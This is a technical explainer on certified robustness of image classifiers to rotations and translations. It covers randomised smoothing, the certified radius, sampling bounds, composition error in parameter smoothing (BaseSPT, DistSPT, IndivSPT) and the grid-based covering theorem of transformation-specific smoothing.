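# Certifying classifiers against rotation and translation with randomised smoothing on a parameter grid

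## Rotated inputs, smoothed classifiers and robustness certificates

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "car" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled pictures, and a small change to a picture can switch their answer even when a person still sees the same object. An adversarial example is a picture altered to cause such a switch. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change in a stated set will switch the classifier's answer on a given input. The changes covered here are one-axis transformations, meaning rotations about one fixed axis or shifts along one, each described by a single number. The certificates use randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's answer on an input with its most frequent answer over many noisy copies of that input.

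### The threat model and the goal

Take a photograph of a car and an adversary who may turn it by any angle between −30° and 30° before the classifier receives it. Write x for the photograph, α for the angle, φ(x, α) for the turned photograph and S for the interval of allowed angles. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS* (short for transformation-specific smoothing), let the adversary pick any α in S and nothing else. The goal for a classifier g is then

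g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in S.

This condition does not depend on how the adversary chooses the angle, so a certificate holds equally against an attacker with full access to the network and against a camera mounted crooked. Computing the certificate requires the upright picture x, because the condition involves it. A deployed system may receive only the rotated picture, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) treat that harder case as a separate kind of guarantee in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

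The function φ rotates the image's coordinates and computes the new pixel values. After a rotation, the pixel positions fall between those of the original, so φ uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest original ones. The corners also need a rule, since a rotation pulls in regions the camera never recorded. Li and colleagues set everything outside the largest centred circle to black.

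*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider threat model, in which the adversary chooses a rotation angle, a horizontal offset and a vertical offset, each within its own limit. Setting any two of these to zero leaves a transformation with only one parameter.

### Why testing many angles is not a proof

The obvious way to test a classifier against rotation is to rotate each image many times and check the classifier's answers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used 31 equally spaced angles between −30° and 30°, and counted a test image as correct only if the classifier classified it correctly at every angle. A standard network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 24.7% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, and from 76.0% to 45.0% on ImageNet, which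 has larger photographs and a thousand classes. Random angles lowered accuracy much less, to 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% on ImageNet.

These figures prove that the networks are fragile, but not that any image is safe, because the tested angles are 2° apart and there are infinitely many others between them. A classifier that is right at 10° and 12° may still be wrong at 11°. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool ImageNet classifiers for 50 random images and found that these angles do not form contiguous ranges.

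The measured accuracy also depends heavily on how thorough the search is. When the same researchers combined rotations with shifts, the standard CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy against a search that follows the gradient of the network's error, 20.1% against the worst of ten random tries, and 2.8% against a full grid. Relying on the gradient search, the standard tool for pixel-level attacks, would have overstated the network's robustness more than twentyfold. Trying more angles can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it, and no finite number of tries can establish how low it would go.

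For this reason Li and colleagues report three accuracies:

- Benign accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the attacks somebody tried.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a proof covers the whole of S.

On 500 ImageNet images, the smoothed classifier classified 231 (46.2%) correctly when they were upright and 189 (37.8%) correctly after attacks using rotations within ±30°. The method proved that 152 (30.4%) were robust to rotations in that range. The true robust accuracy lies between 30.4% and 37.8%, because for 37 images the attacks found no angle that fooled the classifier and the method found no proof of robustness.

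That gap exists because certificates of this kind are sound but not complete (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*). A certificate rules out a change of answer, but the lack of one does not imply that a harmful change exists.

A certificate shows only that the prediction is constant, not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*. A classifier that returns "car" for every picture would be certified on every picture. In an ImageNet experiment with pixel-level certificates, Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained certificates for 70.1% of images but a certified accuracy of only 56.1%, so about one image in seven had a certificate for the wrong class. Certified accuracy excludes those images, but computing it requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have.

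### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, the ordinary trained network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ lands independently on every pixel value:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Earlier researchers had already proved that such a classifier resists small changes, but their guarantees were looser than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight version. Suppose f returns the top class on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and any other class with probability at most pB. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

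R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Closeness here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 0.82.

The reasoning behind the formula starts from the worst base classifier that fits the known probabilities. Picture the noisy copies of x as a round cloud in the space of all images. The base classifier returns "car" on 95% of the cloud and something else on the remaining 5%. An adversary shifts the whole cloud by some vector δ and wants the "car" share to drop below one half. The shift does most harm if the wrong 5% sits entirely on the side towards which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles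 to δ. Cohen and colleagues show that no other arrangement is worse. In that case the "car" share after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A shift of 0.4 can lower the class probability from 95% to about 80%, and a shift of 0.82 can lower it to one half. Other researchers soon published an equivalent result, that Φ⁻¹ of a class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. With σ = 0.5, this value starts at 1.645 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it cannot reach zero, where the probability is one half, before a shift of 0.82.

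The argument holds for any classifier f, so the method works for networks far too large to analyse layer by layer. The radius R depends on f only through the two probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger ball from those probabilities alone, because some base classifier with the same probabilities fails just outside radius R. A real network usually differs from that worst case, so its smoothed version may be more robust than R indicates.

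A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes the image harder to recognise. The base classifier has to recognise objects through the noise, so Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% benign accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, they could certify radius 3.0, but for only 12% of images, and benign accuracy fell to 44%.

### Bounding pA by sampling

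Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. In their experiments, they first run the network on 100 random noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the network predicts that class. The second batch has to be independent of the first because estimating pA from the same copies used to choose the class would tend to overestimate it.

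The count K out of n copies gives a lower bound on pA that holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives explicitly as the 0.001 quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and n − K + 1. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies are classified as "car", the bound is about 0.943 rather than 0.95. The procedure then sets pB = 1 − pA, which is always safe because the probabilities add up to one, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example, using the bound instead of 0.95 reduces the radius from 0.82 to about 0.79. If the bound on pA does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

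The guarantee is probabilistic because the noise is drawn at random. For each image, the chance that the draw produces an invalid radius is at most 0.1%, which allows for an average of up to 0.5 invalid certificates over 500 test images.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/n), which caps R at about 1.5σ for 100 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Certification is slow because it needs so many copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who count 2,000 network evaluations per image as typical, still regard the computation as an obstacle to deployment.

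Two papers improve the statistical estimation in this procedure. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a strictly better version of the Clopper–Pearson interval and a sequential test that stops drawing copies once there is enough evidence. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightens the intervals when several classes compete. This matters most when the wrong answers are spread across many classes. For example, suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.6 and the remaining 40% is spread evenly over forty classes. Setting pB = 0.4 gives a radius of 0.13, whereas the true pB of 0.01 would give 0.64.

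Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) exploits rounding to build a classifier for which the usual procedure certifies radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although all of them have adversarial examples within distance 1. The classifier is artificial, and the paper also gives a fix that needs almost no extra computation.

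### Why the ball does not cover a rotation

The radius R is far too small to cover all the rotated pictures. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 of them by 8 levels each. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. A radius of 0.82 allows each value to change by about half a brightness level if the change is spread evenly.

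A rotation moves every edge in an image. An image whose left half is black and right half is white is an extreme case, but easy to compute. Rotating it by 10° flips roughly 2,200 pixels from one colour to the other, an ℓ2 change of about 80, and rotating it by 1° still produces a change of about 23. To keep the change within 0.82, the angle must not exceed roughly 0.03°. Photographs have softer edges and less contrast, but many more edges, and the mismatch is still orders of magnitude.

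Noise with σ = 0.5 on 150,528 values has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, more than twice the length of the 10° rotation. It does not mask the rotation because its length is spread over as many independent directions as there are values, with only about 0.5 along any one of them. The rotated picture lies 80 units from the original in a single direction, which is 160 standard deviations. For the certified ball to reach that far, σ would have to exceed 20, and since pixel values run from 0 to 1, no classifier could recognise anything through that much noise.

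In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) describe natural variation as large along a few directions and negligible along most others, whereas the ball extends equally in all of them. Attack experiments by Rowe and colleagues are consistent with this mismatch. They tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small changes to every pixel. It classified 84.9% of unmodified images correctly and 56.6% under a pixel-level attack, but only 18.5% under a grid of rotations and shifts, compared with 25.9% for a network without that training.

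The problem is tractable because the adversary still controls only one number, the angle α. As α runs from −30° to 30°, the rotated images trace a single curve through the space of images, and the ball around x contains a tiny piece of that curve. Fischer and colleagues add noise to the angle instead of the pixels, which would be enough if rotating an image twice were the same as rotating it once by the sum of the angles. Li and colleagues keep the pixel noise for rotations and certify a ball at each of many grid points along the curve.

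## Why noise on the rotation angle is not enough for images

Smoothing over the angle means rotating an image by many random angles and returning the class that the base classifier predicts most often. Fischer and colleagues prove that this gives a certificate measured in degrees if two successive rotations always equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. That condition holds for rotations of a geometric plane but not for rotations of a pixel image.

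### A certified radius in degrees

Write ψβ for a transformation with parameter β, such as a rotation by β degrees, and suppose that

ψβ(ψγ(x)) = ψβ+γ(x) for all β and γ.

The classifier smoothed with parameter noise is then

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(ψβ(x)) = c), where β ~ N(0, σ²).

Let pA and pB bound the class probabilities as before, now over random angles instead of pixel noise. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues guarantees that g(ψγ(x)) = g(x) for every γ with

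|γ| ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues, except that σ and the radius are angles. With σ = 30° and pB = 1 − pA, the certificate covers ±30° once pA reaches 0.841, because Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1. The certificate does not depend on how much the pixel values change.

The proof depends on the composition rule at one step. Suppose the adversary turns x by γ before the classifier receives it. The smoothed classifier then turns the picture by a random β, so the base classifier gets ψβ(ψγ(x)). By the composition rule, this is the same picture as ψβ+γ(x), the original turned once by β + γ. Since β follows a bell curve centred on 0, β + γ follows the same curve centred on γ. The adversary has only shifted the noise along the line of angles, and the base classifier's answer at each angle is unchanged. The rest of the proof is the argument for pixel noise, with a one-dimensional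 bell curve in place of the cloud.

Without the composition rule, ψβ(ψγ(x)) can be a picture that no single rotation of x produces. Li, Weber and colleagues explain the problem in terms of overlap in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, a slide presentation of TSS. The class probabilities on noisy copies of the original limit those on noisy copies of the transformed picture when both groups come from the same set of pictures. If the two sets hardly overlap, pA gives almost no information about how the base classifier classifies the transformed picture.

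The rule does hold for some kinds of data. Fischer and colleagues give the example of changing the volume of a sound recording by β decibels. This multiplies the signal by 10^(β/20), so successive changes add up exactly, apart from rounding and clipping when the recording is stored.

### Fifteen degrees twice is not thirty degrees

Bilinear interpolation breaks the rule because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels, so two rotations average them twice. Take a black picture with one white pixel, of value 1, immediately to the right of the centre, and rotate it anticlockwise by an angle θ. The new value at that position comes from the point in the old picture cos θ to the right of the centre and sin θ below it. Of the four pixels averaged at that point, three are black, so the new value is the white pixel's weight, cos θ × (1 − sin θ).

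- One turn by 30° gives 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433.
- One turn by 15° gives 0.966 × 0.741 = 0.716. In the second turn by 15° the other three neighbours are still black, so the value shrinks by the same factor again, to 0.513.

The total angle is the same, but the pictures differ. Rotating the picture by 15° and then by −15° does not restore it either, and leaves the pixel at about 0.57 instead of 1.

The composition error is the difference between the picture turned twice and the picture turned once by the total angle:

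ε(β, γ, x) = ψβ(ψγ(x)) − ψβ+γ(x).

Fischer and colleagues call it the interpolation error, a name that Li and colleagues use for a different quantity.

### Which transformations compose

Li and colleagues state the composition rule in a more general form. They call a transformation φ resolvable if, for every parameter α, there is a function γα such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γα(β)) for every picture x and every β.

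The function γα must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different parameters to the same value, and continuously differentiable with a Jacobian that never vanishes. These conditions let us derive the distribution of the noise on β after γα is applied. The theorem above covers the additive case, where γα(β) = α + β.

Gaussian blur is additive when its parameter is the squared width of the blurring kernel, so a blur of 4 followed by a blur of 5 equals a blur of 9. A combined change of brightness and contrast is resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues add b to every pixel and then multiply the result by e^k. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) is the same as applying (k₁ + k₂, b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂), because the second brightness shift acts on pixels that the first contrast change has already rescaled.

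Shifting an image by whole pixels needs no interpolation, but it leaves a gap on one side. For example, shifting the row of pixels [a, b, c, d] to the right leaves a gap on the left. Whether translations compose depends on how they fill this gap.

With wrap-around, pixels that leave on the right return on the left. Two shifts by one pixel and one shift by two both give [c, d, a, b], so these shifts compose exactly. With black padding, two one-pixel shifts to the right also match one two-pixel shift, since both give [0, 0, a, b]. But one shift right followed by one shift left gives [a, b, c, 0], because d was lost in the first shift.

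Reflection padding fills the gap with a mirror image of the pixels beside it. Li and colleagues classify translation with this padding as additive and certify it on that basis, but the composition rule fails at the border. Shifting the row [a, b, c, d] right by one pixel gives [b, a, b, c], and shifting it by one more gives [a, b, a, b], whereas a single shift by two gives [c, b, a, b]. The results can differ in the filled-in pixels, though they agree everywhere else. A certificate that relies on the composition rule is therefore exact only for wrap-around, unless it also accounts for the border error.

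Whole-pixel shifts have a simpler solution, which Li and colleagues mention for black padding: check them all, since there are only finitely many. Shifts of up to 20 pixels either way along one axis produce 41 pictures, and running the classifier on each shows whether any of these shifts changes the prediction, whatever the padding. Checking takes much more computation when the shift can go in any direction. For example, there are 31,417 whole-pixel shifts of length at most 100.

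Enumeration and the composition rule both fail for shifts by fractions of a pixel. Shifting the row [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] by half a pixel with linear interpolation gives [0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0], and a second half-pixel shift gives [0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25]. A single one-pixel shift gives [0, 0, 0, 1, 0], which is 0.61 away from the twice-shifted row in ℓ2 distance.

### Absorbing the composition error with pixel noise

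Fischer and colleagues keep the noise on the angle and put a second layer of smoothing beneath it. The inner layer is a classifier h smoothed with pixel noise, exactly as in Cohen and colleagues. The construction has four steps:

1. Find a number E that the ℓ2 length of the composition error does not exceed.
2. Require h to have a certified radius of at least E around the picture turned once. The picture turned twice lies within that distance, so h gives both the same class.
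3. Apply noise on the angle to h instead of to the base classifier. As far as the answers of h are concerned, rotations now compose, so the theorem holds and gives a radius in degrees.
4. Allow for failures. For a few random angles β, the error may exceed E. If this happens with probability at most ρ, the proof lets h answer arbitrarily in those cases, which replaces pA with pA − ρ and pB with pB + ρ.

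If h abstains at some random angle, or its certified radius there is below E, that angle counts as a wrong answer.

The nesting multiplies the number of network evaluations. For each ImageNet picture, Fischer and colleagues drew 50 random angles and 2,500 noisy copies at each angle, for a total of 125,000 evaluations, which took about 100 seconds. On CIFAR-10 they used up to 200 angles with 15,000 noisy copies each, or up to three million evaluations per picture.

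The method also works only if E is small, because pixel noise certifies only small ℓ2 distances. Preprocessing the images with a circular black mask, which Li and colleagues also use, and a slight Gaussian blur reduces the error. The blur removes fine detail, where most of the composition error lies. With both steps, the largest error Fischer and colleagues observed on ImageNet was 0.91. It was 9.25 without the blur, 70.66 without the mask, and 75.69 with neither.

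Even an error of about 1 is hard to certify against. In one experiment, E was 1.35 and the pixel noise had σ = 0.55. For h to reach that radius, the base classifier has to return the same class on at least 99.3% of the noisy copies of a rotated image. With σ = 0.5, h could not have reached it, because even 2,500 copies that all receive the same class certify a radius of only 1.34 at the chosen confidence level.

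Smoother interpolation does not help. With bicubic interpolation, which averages over sixteen neighbours instead of four, Fischer and colleagues needed E = 2.5 to cover 99% of ImageNet pictures. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) describes a similar obstacle for scaling, where successive factors multiply instead of adding. Resizing a CIFAR-10 picture and then restoring its original size causes an average error too large for Gaussian pixel noise to absorb while keeping accuracy acceptable.

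### Ignoring the error: BaseSPT

Fischer and colleagues give three versions of smoothing over transformation parameters (SPT). The simplest, BaseSPT, drops the inner layer and treats rotations as if they composed. It works with an ordinary network without retraining, but it does not provide a certificate.

BaseSPT works well as a practical defence. For each test picture, an attacker tried 100 random rotations within ±30° and kept the one that most increased the base classifier's error. On these rotated pictures, BaseSPT raised accuracy from 56% to 76% on ImageNet and from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10. It also raised accuracy from 3% to 53% for shifts of up to four pixels on MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. But the attacker chose angles to fool the base classifier, so angles chosen to fool the smoothed classifier could lower these figures.

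Fischer and colleagues tested whether the theorem's radius holds when its assumption fails. They computed the radius for 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a median of 19°, and tried random rotations within each picture's radius. For 14 of the 30 pictures, at least one rotation changed the answer. With retrained networks and a circular mask, this happened for 10 pictures. When they repeated the test with each twice-turned picture replaced by the same picture turned once by the total angle, all the violations disappeared. The composition error was therefore the cause, and the BaseSPT radius can't be used as an approximate certificate, at least on CIFAR-10. They found no violations on MNIST and one in 30 pictures on ImageNet.

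### Estimating the error in advance: DistSPT

DistSPT includes the inner layer and estimates E before deployment. Fischer and colleagues measure the composition error on 1,000 pictures and choose an E slightly above it. They then test that choice on 1,000 pictures with 8,000 random angles each, which gives a lower bound on the share of pictures for which E is large enough. For each random angle β, they need the largest error over every angle γ the adversary could choose. They bound this error with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through the computation and so covers all values of γ at once.

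The table gives DistSPT's certified accuracy for rotations. The 0° column gives the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly without abstaining.

| Data | E | Pictures for which E holds | Base classifier accuracy | Certified, 0° | Certified, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 89% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 angles | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 32% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 78% | 74% | 61% |
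| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 38% | 23% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 38% | 16% | 6% |

Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images of the same size, and Fischer and colleagues used the same values of E for both. They conclude that the main limit is the base classifier's robustness to pixel noise, not image size.

Fischer and colleagues' headline result, 50% for ±30° on Restricted ImageNet, is weaker than a certificate against every angle. Interval arithmetic was too slow for images this large, so they replaced the maximum over γ with the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that their ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. This limitation does not apply to their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, or to the 30.4% that Li and colleagues certify on the full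 ImageNet with a different method.

Older citations may give a higher figure. In the version published in 2020, Fischer and colleagues reported 73% for rotations of up to ±30° on Restricted ImageNet. Two of the TSS researchers then pointed out an implementation bug, and the table above gives the corrected results. The 73% also included images certified only for small rotations; a quarter of the certified radii were about 12° or less. The corrected equivalent is the 74% in the 0° column, while 61% of images are certified up to 30°. On CIFAR-10, the same count fell from 54% to 31% in the corrected experiments.

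The number of random angles also limits the results. With 50 angles and σ = 30°, a certificate can reach 30° only if h fails at no more than one angle (2%). With 200 angles, h can fail at roughly 18 (9%) and the certificate can still reach 30°. On CIFAR-10, the larger sample raised certified accuracy at ±30° from 19% to 25% but took four times as much computing time.

### Pictures that arrive already rotated

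What Fischer and colleagues call a distributional guarantee is an estimate of how often the classifier will withstand rotations in general. Researchers compute a certificate for each picture in an upright test set, measure the share that is certified robust, and expect the same share of future pictures to be robust. An individual guarantee applies to a single new picture that may already be rotated, and it certifies that the classifier would have given the original the same class.

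For pixel noise, one computation serves both purposes. Distance is symmetric, so if the received picture x′ has a certified radius of 0.8 and the adversary moved it by at most 0.8, the original lies inside the ball around x′ and gets the same class. With rotation, turning x′ back by the adversary's angle produces only a blurred copy of the original, as in the example where a white pixel returned at 0.57. A certificate for every further rotation of x′ may therefore not cover the original. The theorem requires a bound on the composition error of the original x, which the deployed system does not have.

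DistSPT partly solves this problem. Its E holds for a known share of all pictures, so it holds for an unseen original with that probability. Fischer and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST pictures that an attacker had rotated by up to 30° in either direction. For 91 of them, they certified that the received picture and the original had the same class and that this class was correct. The guarantee still depends on the original being a typical picture, and E may be too small for one picture in a hundred.

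A variant of DistSPT computes a separate E for each upright test picture. On ImageNet the average E fell to 0.86, and certified accuracy at ±30° rose to 16% with 200 random angles, again only against random attacks. This variant provides no individual guarantees, because computing E requires the original upright picture.

IndivSPT, the third version, drops the assumption that the original is typical. From the received picture, it computes every original that could have produced it. Each received pixel is a weighted average of four original pixels, and the allowed range of angles limits the weights. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and one original pixel contributed to it with weight 0.8. The other three contributed between 0 and 0.2 in total, so the original pixel is at least (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875. The upper bound would be 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, but no pixel value exceeds 1. Several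 received pixels constrain the same original pixel, and the method keeps only the values that satisfy them all, then repeats the calculation with the narrower intervals, ten times in the experiments. It also splits the range of angles into small pieces. If a piece leaves some pixel with no possible value, the adversary cannot have used an angle from that piece.

The result is an interval for every pixel of the original. Interval arithmetic then bounds the composition error over all pictures within those intervals, including the true original. The inner and outer layers of smoothing work as before. Only IndivSPT is designed to give the full individual guarantee, because its E applies to the picture at hand and does not rely on an average over other pictures.

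The method works for small transformations on MNIST. Fischer and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures three times each with rotations of up to ±10°. The smoothed classifier was correct on 82% of the attacked pictures, and for 81% they could certify that the original had the same class. For shifts of up to one pixel along each axis, the figures were 75% and 59%.

The method fails on ImageNet because the intervals are too wide. E comes out at around 40, but the inner layer can handle at most about 2. People can easily recognise the reconstructed originals, but a few pixels whose values the method cannot determine precisely are enough to inflate the bound. Fischer and colleagues therefore think the reconstruction step could be improved.

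### Describing a rotation as added pixel values

Li and colleagues aim only at the distributional guarantee, so they always start from the upright picture. This lets them avoid the composition error instead of absorbing it. They smooth with pixel noise alone, so the classifier does not apply a second rotation to the picture it receives.

To connect rotations with pixel noise, they define a second class of transformations. A transformation φ is differentially resolvable if some resolvable transformation ψ leads from any one of its outputs to any other. Formally, for every picture x there has to be a function δx with

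φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δx(α, β)) for all α and β.

The ψ used for rotations is the simplest one, which adds a number to each pixel value. Adding δ₁ and then δ₂ is the same as adding δ₁ + δ₂, so these additions compose exactly. The function δx(α, β) is then the difference φ(x, α) − φ(x, β). For instance, the picture at 11° is the picture at 10° plus δx(11°, 10°), the change in each pixel.

Written this way, the equation holds for any transformation, so the definition alone gives no certificate. It becomes useful when the pixel values change continuously with the parameter, or with only finitely many jumps, because the difference is then small for nearby angles. Rotation and scaling both meet this condition. For rotation, pixel noise can certify the picture at 11° from the picture at 10° if the distance between them is less than the certified radius at 10°. Niazi and colleagues note that certificates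 for predefined transformations, including those of Fischer and of Li and their colleagues, are easy to interpret but cover only changes specified in advance.

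## From a finite grid to every angle in between

Li and colleagues aim to choose angles so close together that the certified balls around the pictures at those angles contain every picture in between. A finite number of computations can then cover infinitely many angles.

### The grid theorem

Let x be the upright picture, S the range of angles and α₁, …, α_N the grid points, all inside S. The theorem has three premises:

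1. The smoothed classifier g gives every grid-point picture φ(x, αᵢ) the same class yA, with a certified radius Rᵢ around that picture.
2. Every picture φ(x, α) with α in S lies within ℓ2 distance M of at least one grid-point picture.
3. M is smaller than the smallest of the radii R₁, …, R_N.

The conclusion is that g(φ(x, α)) = yA for every α in S. The smallest M that satisfies the second premise is the covering error,

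M = max over α in S of (min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖).

Each radius Rᵢ comes from the formula of Cohen and colleagues, applied to noisy copies of φ(x, αᵢ).

To prove the theorem, take any angle α in S. Some grid-point picture φ(x, αᵢ) lies within M of φ(x, α), by the second premise. Since M is less than Rᵢ, by the third premise, φ(x, α) lies inside the certified ball around φ(x, αᵢ). The classifier g returns yA everywhere in that ball, by the first premise, including at φ(x, α). Since α was arbitrary, g returns yA for every angle in S.

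The upright picture does not have to be a grid point. With 556 equally spaced angles from −30° to 30°, for example, 0° falls midway between two of them. But 0° still belongs to S, so the theorem also gives g(x) = yA, and g classifies every rotated picture the same way as the upright one.

Checking the first premise takes many evaluations of the network. The second requires a bound on M, which depends only on the picture, the range and the grid. Li and colleagues point out that M can therefore be computed once for a test set and reused for any classifier. It is still the harder quantity to bound, because it is a maximum over infinitely many angles. Checking the third premise requires only comparing two numbers.

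For each angle on the grid, the procedure rotates the upright picture once by that angle and then adds random noise to the pixel values, so no composition error arises. The procedure uses the grid only for certification. When the smoothed classifier classifies a picture, it adds pixel noise but does not use angles, so the same classifier can have separate certificates for rotation and scaling, each from its own grid.

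The proof does not require special training, but without it the first premise usually fails, because the base classifier has to recognise the object at every grid point despite the noise. To certify rotations of up to ±30°, Li and colleagues train the classifier on noisy images rotated by random angles between −35° and 35°.

The argument also works beyond rotated photographs. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a camera that turns or moves along one axis. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to car detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. These detectors return a confidence score instead of a class, so *COMMIT* proves a lower limit on that score over the whole range. It also needs two covering errors, one for the camera image and one for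 the laser points.

### The weakest grid point sets the limit

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the grid has three points, with pB = 1 − pA at each, so that the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA):

| Grid point | pA | Φ⁻¹(pA) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| α₂ | 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| α₃ | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The theorem compares M with the smallest of the three radii, which is 0.64 at α₃. If M is 0.60, the certificate covers every angle from α₁ to α₃. If M is 0.75, there is no certificate, even though the radii at the other two angles are larger than 0.75. Raising pA at α₁ to 0.999 would not change either result, because the smallest radius would still be 0.64.

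The proof allows a less demanding check. A picture at an angle between α₁ and α₂ only has to lie in the ball around one of those two grid pictures, so the radius at α₃ doesn't matter. Each interval between neighbouring grid points can therefore have its own covering error, which only has to be smaller than the radii at its two ends. Suppose this error is 0.75 between α₁ and α₂ and 0.50 between α₂ and α₃. The theorem's condition fails because the larger error, 0.75, exceeds the smallest radius, 0.64. Checking each interval separately certifies the whole range, because 0.75 is less than 0.82 and 0.50 is less than 0.64.

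An even weaker condition is enough, because a picture has to lie in only one ball. Suppose a picture between α₂ and α₃ is 0.70 away from both grid-point pictures. It lies outside the ball of radius 0.64 but inside the one of radius 0.82, so its class is certain. Checking this condition requires the distances to both grid-point pictures, not only to the nearer one.

None of the three papers uses the local check. Li and colleagues compute a separate error bound for each interval but keep only the largest, and the data files they published with their code hold one such number per picture. Hu and colleagues compare the largest gap between neighbouring images in the whole range with the smallest radius in that range. Huang and colleagues use one covering error per sensor for the whole range.

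For rotation, the local check would need almost no extra computation, since the interval bounds are already available. Its benefit depends on the picture. If every interval has the same covering error, there is no gain, because the grid point with the smallest radius is still compared with the same M. The check helps when the largest covering errors and the smallest radii occur at different angles. These angles also have to be some way apart, because σΦ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most the ℓ2 distance between two pictures, so close neighbours have similar radii. A failed interval also shows where to add grid points, whereas a failure of the single comparison suggests refining the entire grid.

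### Many grid points, one error probability

The radii come from sampling, so each has a small chance of being too large. Li and colleagues report 556 grid points for CIFAR-10. If the error probability were 0.1% at each point, the chance that at least one radius is too large could be as high as 55.6%. Their algorithm therefore divides the 0.1% by the number of grid points, so that all the radii are valid together with probability at least 99.9%.

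The division shrinks the radius only slightly because the sampling bound depends weakly on the confidence level. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies that all receive the same class, the largest possible radius falls from about 1.60 to 1.50. If 9,500 of the copies agree, the radius falls from 0.79 to 0.77. Even with 10,000 grid points, the maximum would still be about 1.47.

A yes-or-no certificate does not need this division. Suppose the true radius at one grid point, say 27°, is no larger than M, so the range should not be certified. The procedure certifies the range only if every grid point passes its test, and the point at 27° passes with probability at most 0.1%. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at most 0.1%, however many grid points there are, even if every test is allowed the full 0.1% error. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Dividing the error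 is necessary only when all the radii must hold at once, for example when publishing a separate radius for every angle.

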